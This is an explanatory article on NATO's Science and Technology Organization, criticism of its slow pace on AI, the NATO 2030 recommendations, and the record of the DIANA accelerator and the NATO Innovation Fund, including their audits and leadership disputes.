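# NATO's science and technology system and AI: the criticisms, the reforms and their results

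## How NATO research is organised, and the warnings before 2020

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 states in Europe and North America. Its members do most of their defence research in their own laboratories, with their own money. NATO coordinates part of that work through its Science and Technology Organization (STO), where member and partner states carry out joint research on subjects from anti-submarine warfare to artificial intelligence (AI). Since the mid-2010s, parliamentarians, outside experts and some NATO officials have criticised this system as too slow, underfunded and too dependent on national choices. Over the same period, private companies made most of the advances in AI. After 2020 the allies responded with reforms, including an accelerator for companies, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA).

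### The bodies and who pays for them

Joint research in NATO began in 1952, when the early members set up an advisory group on aerospace. The Science and Technology Organization (STO) received its charter in 2012. It combined two older bodies, the Research and Technology Organization and the NATO Undersea Research Centre, after a 2010 summit decision to reform NATO's agencies, according to NATO's *Science and Technology Organization* (2023).

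A Science and Technology Board (STB) governs the STO. Its members are senior officials who run defence research in their own countries. The NATO Chief Scientist chairs the board and is also the senior scientific adviser to the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main decision-making body. Three executive bodies work under the board.

| Body | Location | Work | Who pays | Expenses, 2024 | Staff, end of 2024 |
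|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Chief Scientist | Brussels | Scientific advice; support for the board | All allies jointly | €6.9 million | 9 |
| Collaboration Support Office | Neuilly-sur-Seine, near Paris | Administration of the joint research programme | All allies jointly | €10.0 million | 50 |
| Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE) | La Spezia, Italy | Research at sea with its own scientists and two ships | Customers, project by project | €32.8 million | 148 |

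These figures come from accounts that NATO's external auditors approved without reservation in the *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025). Excluding €4.4 million that the three bodies paid one another, the STO spent €45.2 million in 2024, up from €38.5 million the year before. The maritime centre accounted for most of that spending, and it is funded by sales to customers such as Allied Command Transformation, one of NATO's two strategic commands. The STO received only €16.9 million in common funding, the money that all allies pay jointly into NATO budgets.

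National scientists, rather than any of the three bodies, carry out most of NATO's joint research. They do so through the Collaborative Programme of Work, a portfolio of joint activities that the Collaboration Support Office only administers. The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *NATO STO*, a public account of the programme for 2024, reports 343 activities under way on 1 January of that year and about 5,000 people involved.

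### One research activity, from idea to report

Suppose a Norwegian defence laboratory wants to test how well image-recognition software works in Arctic light. The rules for 2024 require at least four states to support the idea before work can start. The proposal then goes to one of the STO's scientific and technical committees. In 2024 there were seven, covering fields such as information systems, sensors, vehicles and human factors, and each met twice a year, in spring and autumn.

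If the idea is still rough, the committee asks each state present whether it would put resources into an exploratory team, which tests whether the project is feasible and drafts a full proposal. A more mature idea skips this stage. Either way, the committee must endorse the final proposal unanimously. The activity then goes ahead unless a member of the STB objects within two weeks.

Now the participating states send their scientists, and the states or other supporting organisations cover the cost. For a problem like the Norwegian one, the committee would set up a research task group, which can run for up to three years and include field trials. The group normally ends with a technical report or a demonstration. Each state then decides separately whether to buy anything based on the report.

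So a single state can block a study at either of two points, in the committee or at the board. A state that isn't interested can stay out, and a study needs at least four willing states to go ahead. The states that join decide whom to send, and that decision largely determines how much work gets done. The STB issues research priorities, but the committees use them as a source of ideas or as a check on proposals they already have. The Chief Scientist has a small budget for building up new fields, but otherwise the procedure gives the board no way to order work on AI that states do not want to staff.

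The NATO Science and Technology Organization describes the procedure as agile and low in bureaucracy. The paperwork is fairly light, but the schedule is slow. A proposal that misses the spring meetings waits about six months for the next round, and a full-length task group reports three years after it starts. A group that began in May 2020, when OpenAI published its language model GPT-3, could still have been working when GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

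### Why the accounts do not measure the research

The €45.2 million leaves out nearly everything that states spend on the joint programme. For example, a Norwegian scientist's salary, laboratory and test range appear in Norwegian budgets. The STO's accounts also omit some of the help that states give it directly. Military staff on loan, including the Italian naval crews of the two research ships, do not count as an expense, and host countries provide the premises free or at a nominal charge.

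The best available figure for total contributions comes from Bryan Wells, who was Chief Scientist in 2024. He told Gilbert (2024) for *NATO is boosting AI and climate research*, a news article in *Nature*, that member and partner states together contribute around €350 million a year to the network's work. That is about twenty times what the STO received in common funding. The figure is an official's estimate that can't be checked against the audited accounts, and it covers only the research that states choose to bring into the network, which is a small part of their research.

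### The case for the design

The obvious argument for this system is its low cost. If Wells's estimate is roughly right, €10 million of joint spending on the Collaboration Support Office supports a programme worth about 35 times as much. John-Mikal Størdal, the office's director, described the goal as multiplying what the nations invest, according to Shephard Media's *NATO member states join forces to multiply defence R&D*. A small country that sends two specialists to a task group also gets the results of everyone else's work. Large countries also see a benefit. Walter Jones, who held the American vote on the STB, told visiting parliamentarians in 2016 that "no one has enough funding" to do defence science alone.

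The network also reaches people whom NATO could never hire, because they already work in government laboratories, universities and firms. Each state keeps control of its secrets, since its government decides what to share in each activity and can withhold a sensitive programme without explaining why to thirty others. A central NATO laboratory with a large budget would need members to agree in advance on what to share, and the states with the most to share would probably refuse.

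These arguments are reasonable, but most of the people making them run or govern the system. The thirty-five-fold ratio compares two kinds of spending and does not measure results. Some of the €350 million would presumably have been spent on similar research anyway.

### The warnings of 2016 to 2020

The most persistent early criticism came from the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, where national legislators (266 in 2018) from the member states debate alliance policy. The Assembly is separate from NATO, and its resolutions are not binding. The Secretary General replies to each resolution in writing, but Leona Alleslev, a Canadian member, told Canada's Parliament that there is "no real obligation on NATO's part to respond" (openparliament.ca, 2018).

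After visiting Washington in April 2016, the Assembly's Science and Technology Committee warned that NATO was slowly losing its edge in military technology (*As NATO's edge in military technology erodes, science and technology is critical*, 2016). It relied mainly on expert judgement rather than measurement, citing a remark by John Chipman, then head of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, that the West's lead was narrowing.

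Numbers followed a year later. Thomas Marino, a US congressman, wrote the committee's 2017 general report, *Maintaining NATO's Technology Edge* (2017). Marino's draft, as summarised in the Assembly's *Lawmakers warn NATO on technology investment shortfalls* (2017), contained these figures:

- Spending by allies belonging to the European Defence Agency, an EU body, fell by 23.5% between 2006 and 2012.
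- Russian defence research and development doubled between 2012 and 2015.
- Chinese defence research was thought to be growing in line with total Chinese defence spending, which had risen by 150% in a decade.

The figures show that many European allies had cut back while two rivals were spending more, but Marino drew a broader conclusion than they support. The European series stops five years before the report, covers the years of the financial crisis, and leaves out the United States, by far the largest spender in the alliance. The Chinese figure is inferred from the total defence budget. The three periods do not match, and growth rates alone cannot show who was ahead. The committee adopted the report unanimously in Bucharest that October.

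At the Bucharest meeting, Thomas Killion, then Chief Scientist, explained why armed forces were falling behind commercial technology. He said that industry had overtaken governments as the main investor in research, and that the military still led only in electronic warfare and advanced weapons, according to the German delegation's record, the Bundestag's *63. Jahrestagung der Parlamentarischen Versammlung der NATO* (2019). He named AI among the technologies coming from the market. Private firms also paid scientists salaries that governments could not match, he said in the Assembly's *Military tech edge at risk, NATO member governments warned* (2017).

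Tim Webb, a NATO official responsible for delivering military capabilities, said that decades had typically passed between research on a military technology and its deployment. Martin Hill, who chaired NATO's industrial advisory group, blamed allies for wanting different specifications for the same equipment, and industry for unrealistic promises on price and delivery. Hill also warned that the defence industry might disappear, but he represented that industry, so his warning should be treated with some caution. The delay Webb described is hard to blame on the STO, because a three-year task group accounts for little of it. Most of the time passes in development, testing and purchasing, which are largely national responsibilities.

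The committee heard similar testimony on later visits. The Assembly's *Defence Innovation and Experimentation Vital to Maintain NATO's S&T Edge* (2019) reports that Simon Cholerton, chief scientific adviser at the British defence ministry, told members in London in June 2019 that, niche areas aside, "the days of transforming technology through defence are over". NATO (2018) had already acknowledged in its science and technology strategy that commercialisation, civilian investment and advances in dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, had challenged its advantage since 2013.

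### Complaints about governments and complaints about NATO

The parliamentarians tended to call all of this "the eroding edge". However, they directed their demands at two different audiences, which Resolution 453 distinguishes most clearly. The Assembly adopted the resolution in November 2018 after a report by Alleslev (NATO Parliamentary Assembly, 2019).

The Assembly asked each ally to spend 2% of national income on defence by 2024, to put at least 20% of its defence budget into new equipment and research, and to discuss seriously whether to publish what it spends on defence research. No NATO body could do any of this for them. The 20% target is also a weak way to raise research funding, because a government can meet it by buying existing tanks and aircraft without funding any new research. European allies and Canada increased defence spending by 20% in real terms in 2025, to $574 billion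 (Airforce Technology, 2026), but that total does not show whether research funding rose. In its strategy of the same year, NATO (2025) still called for greater investment in science and technology.

The complaints about NATO's own bodies concerned how they worked. The Assembly asked for a more risk-tolerant culture, more prototypes and trials, "seed money" for demonstrations and quick studies, and more work on autonomy, big data and AI. It also wanted research to connect with the NATO Defence Planning Process, the recurring cycle in which NATO sets the military capabilities it asks each ally to provide. It requested a full review of the STO's workload and staffing, and an analysis of whether the maritime centre's financial model was fit for purpose. That model was still in place in 2024, when the STO's managers listed the centre's long-term investment planning among the points needing further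 analysis or improvement.

In April 2018, *Transatlantic Perspectives on Defense Innovation*, a Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, said that NATO's limited budgets and bureaucratic processes made it hard to attract the attention of commercial technology companies. This was arguably a more serious problem for AI than the pace of any task group. The STO's procedure depends on governments being able to volunteer the relevant experts, and by then many AI experts worked for companies with no particular reason to take part.

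Both sets of complaints apply to seed money for quick studies. A seed fund would let NATO start work without first finding four willing states, but the allies would have to pay for it jointly, and the existing design keeps joint payments small. Alleslev was still asking for such a fund on 17 September 2020, when she presented a draft of her special report *Defence Innovation* (2020). She argued that allies remained second to none in many fields of research and were now in a "technology adoption race", a contest over who puts new technology to use first. She also called for more national support for NATO's research network, according to the Assembly's *NATO Parliamentarians Highlight Need to Speed Up Defence Innovation* (2020). By then NATO had appointed two groups of outside experts, one to consider the alliance's future and one to advise it on new technologies.

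## The NATO 2030 recommendations and the decision to create an accelerator, 2020 to 2022

At a meeting in London in December 2019, allied leaders asked Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg to find ways of strengthening the alliance's political side. In April 2020 he appointed a Reflection Group of ten experts, led by Thomas de Maizière, a former German defence minister, and A. Wess Mitchell, a former US assistant secretary of state. He asked for their advice on unity and consultation among the allies and on NATO's political response to threats, but not on research policy.

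The group worked entirely by video because of the pandemic. It held more than ninety meetings with over two hundred people, including officials from all thirty countries then in NATO, scholars, and business and technology leaders. Its report, *NATO 2030: United for a New Era* (2020), covers subjects from Russia to pandemics, with three pages on technology (29 to 31). Interviews like these are a good way to find out what governments might accept but a poor way to measure whether NATO was falling behind in AI, and the technology chapter contains no figures on that question.

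### What the technology chapter asked for

The chapter deals with emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs), NATO's label for a list of new technologies, including AI, that it expects to change warfare. The group feared that rivals could pull ahead in these fields, and that allies would quarrel over sharing technology or end up with forces that could not work together.

Allies had endorsed a roadmap for EDTs in 2019, and the group wanted them to agree a strategy for carrying it out "as soon as possible". It proposed a digital summit where governments and companies would look for gaps in allied cooperation on AI, from research to rules for its use. It recommended that NATO train its leaders and staff in AI, recruit specialists and use AI in planning exercises. The group also wanted partnerships with companies outside the traditional defence industry. Selected technology firms would mentor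 and train NATO personnel.

The tenth and last recommendation was that NATO "should consider developing a North Atlantic equivalent" of either the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) or the European Defence Fund. A key aim would be an AI-focused research agenda. DARPA commissions high-risk research for the US military, and its own managers decide which problems to attack. The European Defence Fund, an EU programme with about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, pays companies and institutes from several member states to carry out joint projects, so it depends on firms from different countries forming a consortium. The group only asked NATO to "consider" the idea, and it did not propose a budget or choose between the two models.

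The group did not propose changing the national basis of the system. It said that national governments were primarily responsible for developing and introducing advanced capabilities, with NATO coordinating. The group did not mention the STO or the STB in these pages, which is strange because the chapter ends by proposing a new body to promote research. It is impossible to tell whether the group thought the STO inadequate or had not considered it.

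### The four-year planning cycle

In its fifth recommendation, on the NATO Defence Planning Process, the group wanted NATO to include new technologies in the capabilities it asks of each ally, and in judgements about whether an ally carries a fair share of the burden. It also asked NATO to review whether four years was too long a period for bringing EDTs into the process.

A calculation shows why four years could be too long for AI. If, for illustration, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubled every nine months, it would grow 16-fold during a full-length STO task group of three years and about 40-fold over four years. In a two-year cycle it would grow about sixfold.

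A 40-fold rise in chip sales does not measure military usefulness, because chips are only an input. It does not mean that image-recognition software is 40 times more accurate, or that it works in snow. An armed force also needs suitable data, secure networks, testing and trained users, and there is no reason to expect these to improve at the same rate.

A long planning cycle doesn't necessarily produce obsolete equipment either. If NATO asks an ally to be able to sort drone footage within minutes, that requirement can outlast several generations of software, although a requirement for specific software will age very quickly. Growth at anything like the assumed pace would be a good reason to review the cycle, as the group asked, but it would not show how long the cycle should be.

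### Advice from technologists and from outside NATO

The Advisory Group on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, which Stoltenberg announced in July 2020, had twelve members from universities and industry. Its first annual report, for 2020, was more practical than the Reflection Group's chapter. According to NATO, the members advised on how to finance innovation, build a network of innovation centres, choose business models and raise technical literacy across the organisation. Deeph Chana, the group's chair, thought NATO should become "an active participant in research and development", as quoted in Imperial College London's *NATO should be a global driver of a values-based innovation agenda*.

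The Advisory Group's annual report for 2021 describes the members' earlier advice in more detail. They had wanted NATO to take shares in companies, from seed funding up to venture capital, and to have a NATO-wide network of accelerators, programmes that help young companies develop and sell their technology. DIANA resembles that network much more closely than it resembles DARPA. But the claim that DIANA came from the group's advice is the group's own, and its members helped draft DIANA's charter, so their praise for its progress is not an outside assessment.

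In June 2021, shortly before a NATO summit in Brussels, Soare (2021) published an independent criticism of NATO in *Innovation as Adaptation*, a brief for the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank. She argued that NATO changed in small steps and that this was "too slow and inflexible" for competition with China and Russia. She objected in particular to tying innovation to NATO's policy cycles, which last about a decade. Her evidence was mostly the history of earlier NATO reforms, and she gave no figures comparing NATO's pace with its rivals'. She also thought the current effort was far faster and larger than anything NATO had tried before.

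Soare made five proposals:

- a civil-military body to track new technologies, including transfers of critical ones to countries outside the alliance and its partners
- clear priorities, with more attention to combinations of technologies, such as AI with autonomous systems
- benchmarks that tie innovation to measurable gains in military capability, deterrence and resilience
- more sharing of technology, so that smaller allies could specialise and none fell behind
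- closer work with the EU, through a joint task force with renewable two-year mandates

The benchmarks were probably the most useful of the five, because without them NATO might never learn whether its initiatives had improved allied forces.

Soare also warned that the planned accelerator might help to create a "two-tier alliance" of technology haves and have-nots. The United States, France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands already had national approaches to adopting EDTs, while for most Central and Eastern European allies military use of these technologies was a distant prospect. An accelerator that chooses companies purely on merit will tend to favour countries that already have many strong start-ups, but one that spreads its places evenly among countries may have to turn down better technology.

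### What became of the recommendations

Stoltenberg had by then reduced the Reflection Group's advice to a few proposals. He wrote to allied ambassadors on 11 February 2021 that NATO staff were examining all 138 of the group's recommendations (Stoltenberg, 2021, *Food for Thought Paper*). The table shows what happened to the recommendations most relevant to AI. "Unclear" means that the outcome is not known, not that the allies refused.

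| Recommendation | What followed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agree a strategy for EDTs and start carrying it out | Defence ministers endorsed a strategy in February 2021, then a separate one for AI that October, which NATO revised in 2024 | Strategies agreed |
| Hold a digital summit of governments and companies | NATO held a dialogue with the private sector on 25 November 2020, the date on the group's report | Summit itself unclear |
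| Build EDTs into defence planning | Stoltenberg's paper of February 2021 contained no such proposal | Unclear |
| Review the four-year period | No review appeared in the same paper | Unclear |
| Improve AI skills among leaders and staff | Work on a staff skills policy was under way in 2021 | Started, results unclear |
| Widen ties with companies, some of which would train NATO staff | DIANA and a venture fund for start-ups | Partly done |
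| Consider an equivalent of DARPA or the European Defence Fund, with an AI-focused research agenda | DIANA and a venture fund | Allies chose different bodies |

The allies moved fastest on strategy documents, which matter but which ministers can endorse without buying or testing anything. Ministers endorsed the EDT strategy within three months of the group's report. They agreed NATO's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021, according to Aus-City's *NATO sharpens its technological edge* (2021), a repost of a NATO newsletter. NATO's public summary lists six principles for the use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. NATO revised the strategy in July 2024, taking account of generative AI, which produces text and images, and calling for an alliance-wide network for testing AI systems.

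Defence planning would have put more pressure on governments, because it produces targets for each ally. Stoltenberg's February paper proposed making national targets part of the planning process, but these were for resilience, meaning the ability of infrastructure and public services to withstand attack. Four months later Soare was still asking for benchmarks to connect innovation to military capabilities.

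The Reflection Group wanted technology firms to mentor NATO, but the help now goes mainly the other way, with DIANA providing mentors for technology firms.

### From a possible agency to an opt-in accelerator

The February paper already omitted the idea of an agency like DARPA. In it, Stoltenberg proposed a "NATO defence innovation initiative" that could work with start-ups on dual-use technology, support research projects and bring companies together with universities. He warned that a technology gap between allies would weaken their ability to fight together. He also called for a substantial rise in common funding for deployments, air policing and exercises, but did not list innovation among its uses.

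Only part of what happened over the next four months is known. Soare reported that the initiative met "political roadblocks", after which the allies settled on a more flexible accelerator that governments could choose to join and that participants would fund outside NATO's common budgets. She did not say which governments objected or why, but money was probably one reason. Tigner (2021), reporting for the defence publication Janes, called both the accelerator and the separate plan for more common funding "controversial". An opt-in body avoids a dispute over money because a reluctant government can let the others go ahead without paying anything itself.

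The drawback of that solution was clear from the start. On 1 June 2021, after a meeting of defence ministers, Tigner asked Stoltenberg how allies that did not pay would get access to the accelerator's technology. Stoltenberg said it was too early to give details, but that they would "not have the same access" as those that took part (NATO 2021, transcript). In the same answer he presented the accelerator as a way to prevent gaps between allies. Restricting access conflicts with that aim if the weaker allies are the ones that stay out.

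At the Brussels summit on 14 June, leaders agreed to launch the accelerator. They also agreed to set up the NATO Innovation Fund, a venture capital fund separate from DIANA, for allies "who so wish", as Agence Europe reported. Defence ministers formally approved both measures in October, according to C4ISRNET's *NATO ups the ante on disruptive tech, artificial intelligence* (2021), and seventeen allies took the lead on the fund. In remarks at the signing ceremony, published by NATO (2021), Stoltenberg thanked allies that had already offered sites for DIANA and said the fund would attract other public and private investors.

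Foreign ministers approved DIANA's charter on 7 April 2022. An Estonian-British bid won the European office, while Canada was considering whether to host the North American one, according to NATO (2022). Leaders endorsed the charter in Madrid that June. The endorsement came nineteen months after the Reflection Group's report, and DIANA had not yet selected any companies.

The opt-in principle led to wider participation in DIANA than in the fund. Every NATO member has a seat on DIANA's board, while 24 of the 32 allies belong to the fund, according to NATO's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)* (2025). DIANA runs on what NATO calls joint funding, in which participating states share costs under a formula they have agreed among themselves, according to DIANA's *Office of the Financial Controller*. The allies outside the fund include small states such as Montenegro and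 North Macedonia, but also the United States, France and Canada. Since some of the alliance's strongest technology powers stayed out, the division is not simply the one Soare feared.

### What the compromise left out

Defense News' *NATO unveils tech accelerator footprint with plans for over 60 sites* (2022) described DIANA as based on DARPA. It also reported plans for more than fifty test centres and about ten accelerator sites, where start-ups would get finance, mentoring and business contacts. Such a network is a different kind of organisation from DARPA, which affects the problems DIANA can work on.

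Suppose, in the Norwegian laboratory's case, that nobody yet knows how to make image recognition reliable in Arctic light. A programme manager at an agency like DARPA would define the problem, pay several university and company teams to work on it for a few years, and drop the approaches that failed. The work could start without a product or a company that wanted to sell one.

As an accelerator, DIANA relies on companies. It publishes a challenge, chooses among the firms that apply, and gives the winners grants, mentors and access to test centres without taking shares in them. A firm that makes cameras for ski resorts might apply and adapt its software for military use. If the problem first needs five years of university research, there may be no suitable applicant.

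A venture fund would buy shares in the camera firm and hope that they rose in value. The Advisory Group wanted the NATO Innovation Fund to invest for the long term and put strategic aims ahead of profit, but it also hoped that returns would eventually make the fund self-sustaining. A fund that seeks returns has little reason to back a tool that only three Arctic armies will buy.

So the main loss was a joint body with the authority and money to commission research before a company had anything to sell. The agenda also broadened beyond AI, which in 2022 was one of DIANA's seven priority technologies, alongside fields such as quantum technology and space. The allies did not create the "NATO Investment Bank" that Soare attributed to both expert groups, though the Reflection Group's technology chapter does not mention a bank.

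DARPA's budget of about $4 billion a year is also several hundred times larger than DIANA's spending in 2023, which NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2023 Financial Statements* (2025) put at €9.4 million. The comparison overstates the difference because DIANA launched its first pilot challenges only that year, but no plausible growth would have closed the gap soon.

There is still a decent case for the compromise. DARPA works partly because its managers can take risks without asking many people for permission. A NATO copy would have answered to thirty governments, each with its own companies to promote and secrets to protect, and might have ended up following the STO's procedures despite being modelled on DARPA. The STO already gave government scientists a way to work together. The Advisory Group thought NATO lacked an effective way to engage with universities and smaller companies, and an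 accelerator addresses that directly.

The group had asked for more, a "rapid adoption service" that would take technology from concept through testing into use. DIANA can introduce a company to military buyers, but a defence ministry still has to place the order.

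## DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund in practice

DIANA gives companies grants, and the NATO Innovation Fund buys shares in them. Both started work in 2023, and neither buys equipment for armed forces.

### How a company passes through DIANA

The firm that makes cameras for ski resorts and hopes to sell image-recognition software to Arctic armies can apply only after DIANA sets a suitable challenge. The board decides the general direction, and a challenge manager turns a military problem into a competition. DIANA's charter, quoted in the auditors' published report on the 2024 accounts, allows a challenge only if there is strong potential for several allies, or NATO itself, to adopt the results. The products should also be able to succeed commercially.

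If DIANA chooses the firm, DIANA pays it €100,000 in full about a month after the two sign a grant agreement. For six months the firm attends training, works with mentors and improves its software. NATO says the mentors include scientists, military users and government purchasing experts. The firm can try its software at DIANA's test centres, which are existing laboratories and field sites, and can get extra money for the trials. It then reports on its own progress.

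DIANA picks a few companies for a second phase worth up to €300,000 each. In 2024 it paid this in two halves, and released the second only if the company had met agreed milestones. Companies use the money to demonstrate their product and plan how armed forces could bring it into service, while DIANA introduces them to investors and possible buyers. The charter's test of "strong potential" applies when DIANA designs the challenge, and it doesn't oblige any ally to buy from the winner.

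### What the fund does differently

The NATO Innovation Fund plans to invest over 15 years. It gives priority to companies that have been through DIANA and have their headquarters in one of the fund's member countries. An American start-up can win a DIANA grant but does not get this priority, because the United States is not a member of the fund.

About 20% of the NATO Innovation Fund's money goes into other venture funds (Lunden, 2026, *NATO Innovation Fund appoints Nur Özdemir as its newest partner*). One of these, Twin Track Ventures, aims to invest between £150,000 and £500,000 in very young companies, according to the NATO Innovation Fund. The fund also takes part in much larger deals. In June, it announced that it was putting more money into Stark, a European maker of drones and other unmanned systems, as part of a €500 million financing round (NATO Innovation Fund, 2026). Stark plans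 to raise its output to thousands of systems a month.

On 21 November 2026, Canada became the fund's 25th member and the first from North America (Department of National Defence, *Canada to Join the NATO Innovation Fund*, 2026). Canada's €64.6 million commitment took total commitments above €1.1 billion (Dina, *Canada joins the NATO Innovation Fund, its 25th ally, with €64.6m*, 2026).

### The record against the Advisory Group's yardstick

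DIANA grew quickly in its first years. The table combines the audited accounts with the budget for 2025.

| Year | Challenges and companies | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Three pilot challenges; 44 companies in the first intake | €9.4 million spent |
| 2024 | Ten of the 44 enter the second phase; five new challenges; 73 companies chosen for 2025 | €24.5 million spent, from a budget of €30 million |
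| 2025 | The 73 companies take part in the first phase | Budget of €50 million |

Thirty of DIANA's first 44 companies were in Europe. Its network roughly doubled between August 2023 and June 2025, from 11 accelerator sites and 91 test centres to more than 20 accelerator sites and more than 180 test centres.

These figures describe DIANA's activity, and most of them say little about its results. A better yardstick is available in the NATO Advisory Group on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies' *Annual Report 2021* (2021), which proposed that DIANA count five things:

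- companies chosen for the programme
- companies that had used a test centre
- companies that had raised further investment
- companies that had won contracts with defence agencies or other customers
- companies working on technology that mattered to a particular sector

The audited accounts and NATO's 2025 description of DIANA give a number only for the first. They show that DIANA awarded about €1 million for trials in 2024, but not how many companies carried them out. They do not say how many companies found investors or won military contracts, and they give no figures on adoption, meaning purchase and routine use by armed forces. They also do not sort the companies by technology, so they do not show how many work on AI.

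The Advisory Group warned that DIANA's full impact would be hard to judge in the early years, and that its leaders would have to resist short-term thinking. This warning is fair for the 73 companies that started in 2025, but less convincing for the ten that received second-phase grants in 2024. Two years is probably too short for an army to introduce a new system widely, but it is long enough to report whether any of the ten has sold anything to an army.

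The group set a broader test for the fund. Its investments should grow in value, allied forces should adopt the technology, and civil society should benefit. Stark's financing round shows that investors will put a lot of money into one of the fund's companies, but not what return the fund will eventually make or how well the drones perform.

### What the auditors found

DIANA began with borrowed money, including an interest-free loan of €22 million from NATO's military headquarters in Europe. Its managers had to submit their 2023 accounts twice. The first version put the loan in the wrong part of the cash-flow statement and did not disclose that the board had decided to keep €7.5 million of unspent money for a later project. The auditors classed both as material misstatements, errors large enough to mislead a reader of the accounts.

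The auditors also objected to how DIANA had bought services. NATO's rules required international competition for contracts above €160,000. Without formal approval for an exception, DIANA gave two contracts worth €2.98 million to a consortium that prepared and taught its training course, and another worth up to €1.9 million to a non-profit adviser. DIANA's managers argued that the board had heard about the contracts and raised no objection, but the auditors did not accept this as approval, according to NATO's 2023 audit report. The managers had been struggling to hire. All three people they had offered jobs as challenge managers had refused, citing pay and the cost of living.

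In their audit of 2024, the auditors found that purchasing had improved and closed their earlier complaint about it. But the accounts needed correcting again because the first version recorded about €10 million in loan proceeds that DIANA had not received that year. It was the third successive set of accounts in which the auditors had found material misstatements. They also criticised recruitment because temporary staff had voted on panels that led to 14 permanent appointments. DIANA replied that when it became a NATO body in July 2023, its managing director was the only permanent civilian employee.

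The most important new finding was that DIANA did little to check how companies spent its grants. In 2024 it awarded €7.4 million in first-phase grants, €3 million in second-phase grants and about €1 million for testing. It did not require companies to account for how they spent the first two kinds of grant, and the agreements gave it no right to inspect their books. For tests, it accepted the companies' own invoices in place of bills from the test centres. The auditors warned that this could raise the risk of misuse or fraud, though they did not report finding any.

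DIANA agreed to ask for more financial reporting. It resisted paying the first €100,000 in instalments, because companies mainly use that money to take part in the programme, and DIANA already tracks whether they do. Its position seems reasonable for a small grant over six months. The Advisory Group had wanted DIANA to be agile and tolerant of risk, and heavy reporting would put off some of the small firms it needs. But the risk worth tolerating is that a technology fails, and DIANA can accept that risk and still ask to see a test centre's bill.

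The auditors gave an unqualified opinion in both years. They judged that the corrected accounts fairly presented DIANA's finances, and they came across nothing to suggest that money had been used improperly.

None of this shows whether DIANA works, because a company's record-keeping doesn't show whether its technology is useful. The camera firm, for example, could document every euro and still produce software that fails in snow. The auditors say they did not set out to judge even the effectiveness of DIANA's internal controls. Judging the programme would require following companies after they leave it and comparing them with similar applicants that DIANA turned down.

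### Departures, a disputed chairman and new partners

Deeph Chana, who had chaired the Advisory Group when it proposed those measures, later became DIANA's managing director. He left in June 2025, according to *NATO tech accelerator hires new interim managing director amid shakeup* (Sraders, 2025), an article in Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups. James Appathurai, a senior NATO official, became interim head on 1 July and promised "more defence, more NATO and more rapid adoption". By October 2026 Jyoti Hirani-Driver was acting managing director. She had also signed DIANA's 2024 accounts under that title.

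Sraders and Pratty (2025) reported in *The €1bn NATO Innovation Fund loses another partner, hires two* that by July 2025 four of the fund's five founding partners, the people who choose and manage its investments, had left or were about to leave. They also described growing tension between the fund and its board. One former partner has since taken legal action over pay, according to a 2026 Sifted podcast.

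Sifted also reported concerns about Klaus Hommels, the German investor who chaired the fund's board and also led Lakestar, a venture capital firm. Lakestar and the NATO fund both held shares in ARX Robotics, which makes unmanned ground vehicles, and in the space company Isar Aerospace. Lakestar was raising money for its own defence fund and mentioned Hommels's NATO role in its pitch to investors. The NATO fund said that suggestions that board members had undue influence over its investments were "categorically and demonstrably false".

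Hommels stepped down as chairman in September 2025, and his deputy, Fiona Murray, replaced him, according to *Nato Innovation Fund chair Klaus Hommels steps down following criticism* (Sraders and Pratty, 2025). The NATO Innovation Fund (2025) announced that he would chair a new advisory council, whose members include NATO's deputy secretary general.

Venture funds often invest side by side, and the Advisory Group had hoped that this one would attract others. Shared holdings therefore do not show that Hommels influenced any decision. But they mean he could have gained privately from the fund's choices, which is a problem for a body spending public money even if he never acted on that interest. The departures are easier to interpret, because a fund that asks governments to be patient for 15 years is in a weak position if most of its original investors leave within about two years.

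By late 2026, both bodies were seeking closer ties with military users. On 29 October, DIANA and Ukraine signed a memorandum on developing and testing technology together (NATO, 2026). It was DIANA's first such agreement with a partner country. DIANA will help Ukrainian companies deal with NATO's requirements and find test sites, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO and Ukraine deepen tech ties, citing lessons from wartime innovation* (2026).

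*Ukraine and NATO DIANA sign a memorandum to deepen defense innovation cooperation* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a more ambitious arrangement. The ministry expects Ukraine's combat experience to influence DIANA's competitions, some testing to take place in Ukraine, and joint projects to receive extra funding, though it gives no amount. The main attraction for DIANA is probably learning quickly from soldiers what does not work. Hirani-Driver called the memorandum "a beginning", which is accurate because the two sides have announced no joint product or purchase under it.

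On 4 November the fund's leaders and company representatives met the North Atlantic Council to discuss how to strengthen defence innovation, according to NATO (2026). The Brussels Times' *NATO’s €1 billion venture fund seeks cutting-edge tech for defence dominance* (2026) reports that NATO described the fund as a way to turn new ideas into capabilities that allies can use.

### Is the problem money or orders?

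Two years before most of these changes, Raquel Jorge Ricart of the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argued that the main difficulty lay with national governments. In *NATO Defense Innovation and Deep Tech* (Carnegie Europe, 2023), she wrote that DIANA and the fund would succeed only if allies adopted the technology the two supported. She made three main criticisms.

Her first concern was political will. Allies had offered sites and joined boards but were less keen to pay, and some preferred to focus on national programmes. On governance, she found little formal coordination of national efforts, and what existed was voluntary. She also thought countries with test centres might get better access to contracts, a more specific version of the earlier worry about a two-tier alliance.

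Her third criticism was about funding. She compared the fund's €1 billion over 15 years with an EU defence innovation scheme worth nearly €2 billion over seven. Spread evenly, that is about €67 million a year against €286 million. The comparison is a little unfair, because a venture fund normally invests most of its money in the early years and then holds its shares until it can sell them. Her figures for private investment are better evidence that NATO's fund can only be a small investor. Between 2020 and 2022, venture capital investment in "deep tech", meaning companies built on difficult science or engineering, came to $166 billion in the United States and $52 billion in Europe.

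Jorge Ricart was writing roughly two months after DIANA launched its pilot challenges, so she was making predictions before there were results to examine. Some later evidence supports her on allies' willingness to pay. At the end of 2024 they had not paid €7.4 million of the contributions DIANA had requested for 2023 and 2024. But they had also approved a 2025 budget two-thirds larger than the previous one, and Canada, which she listed among the countries avoiding the fund, has since joined it.

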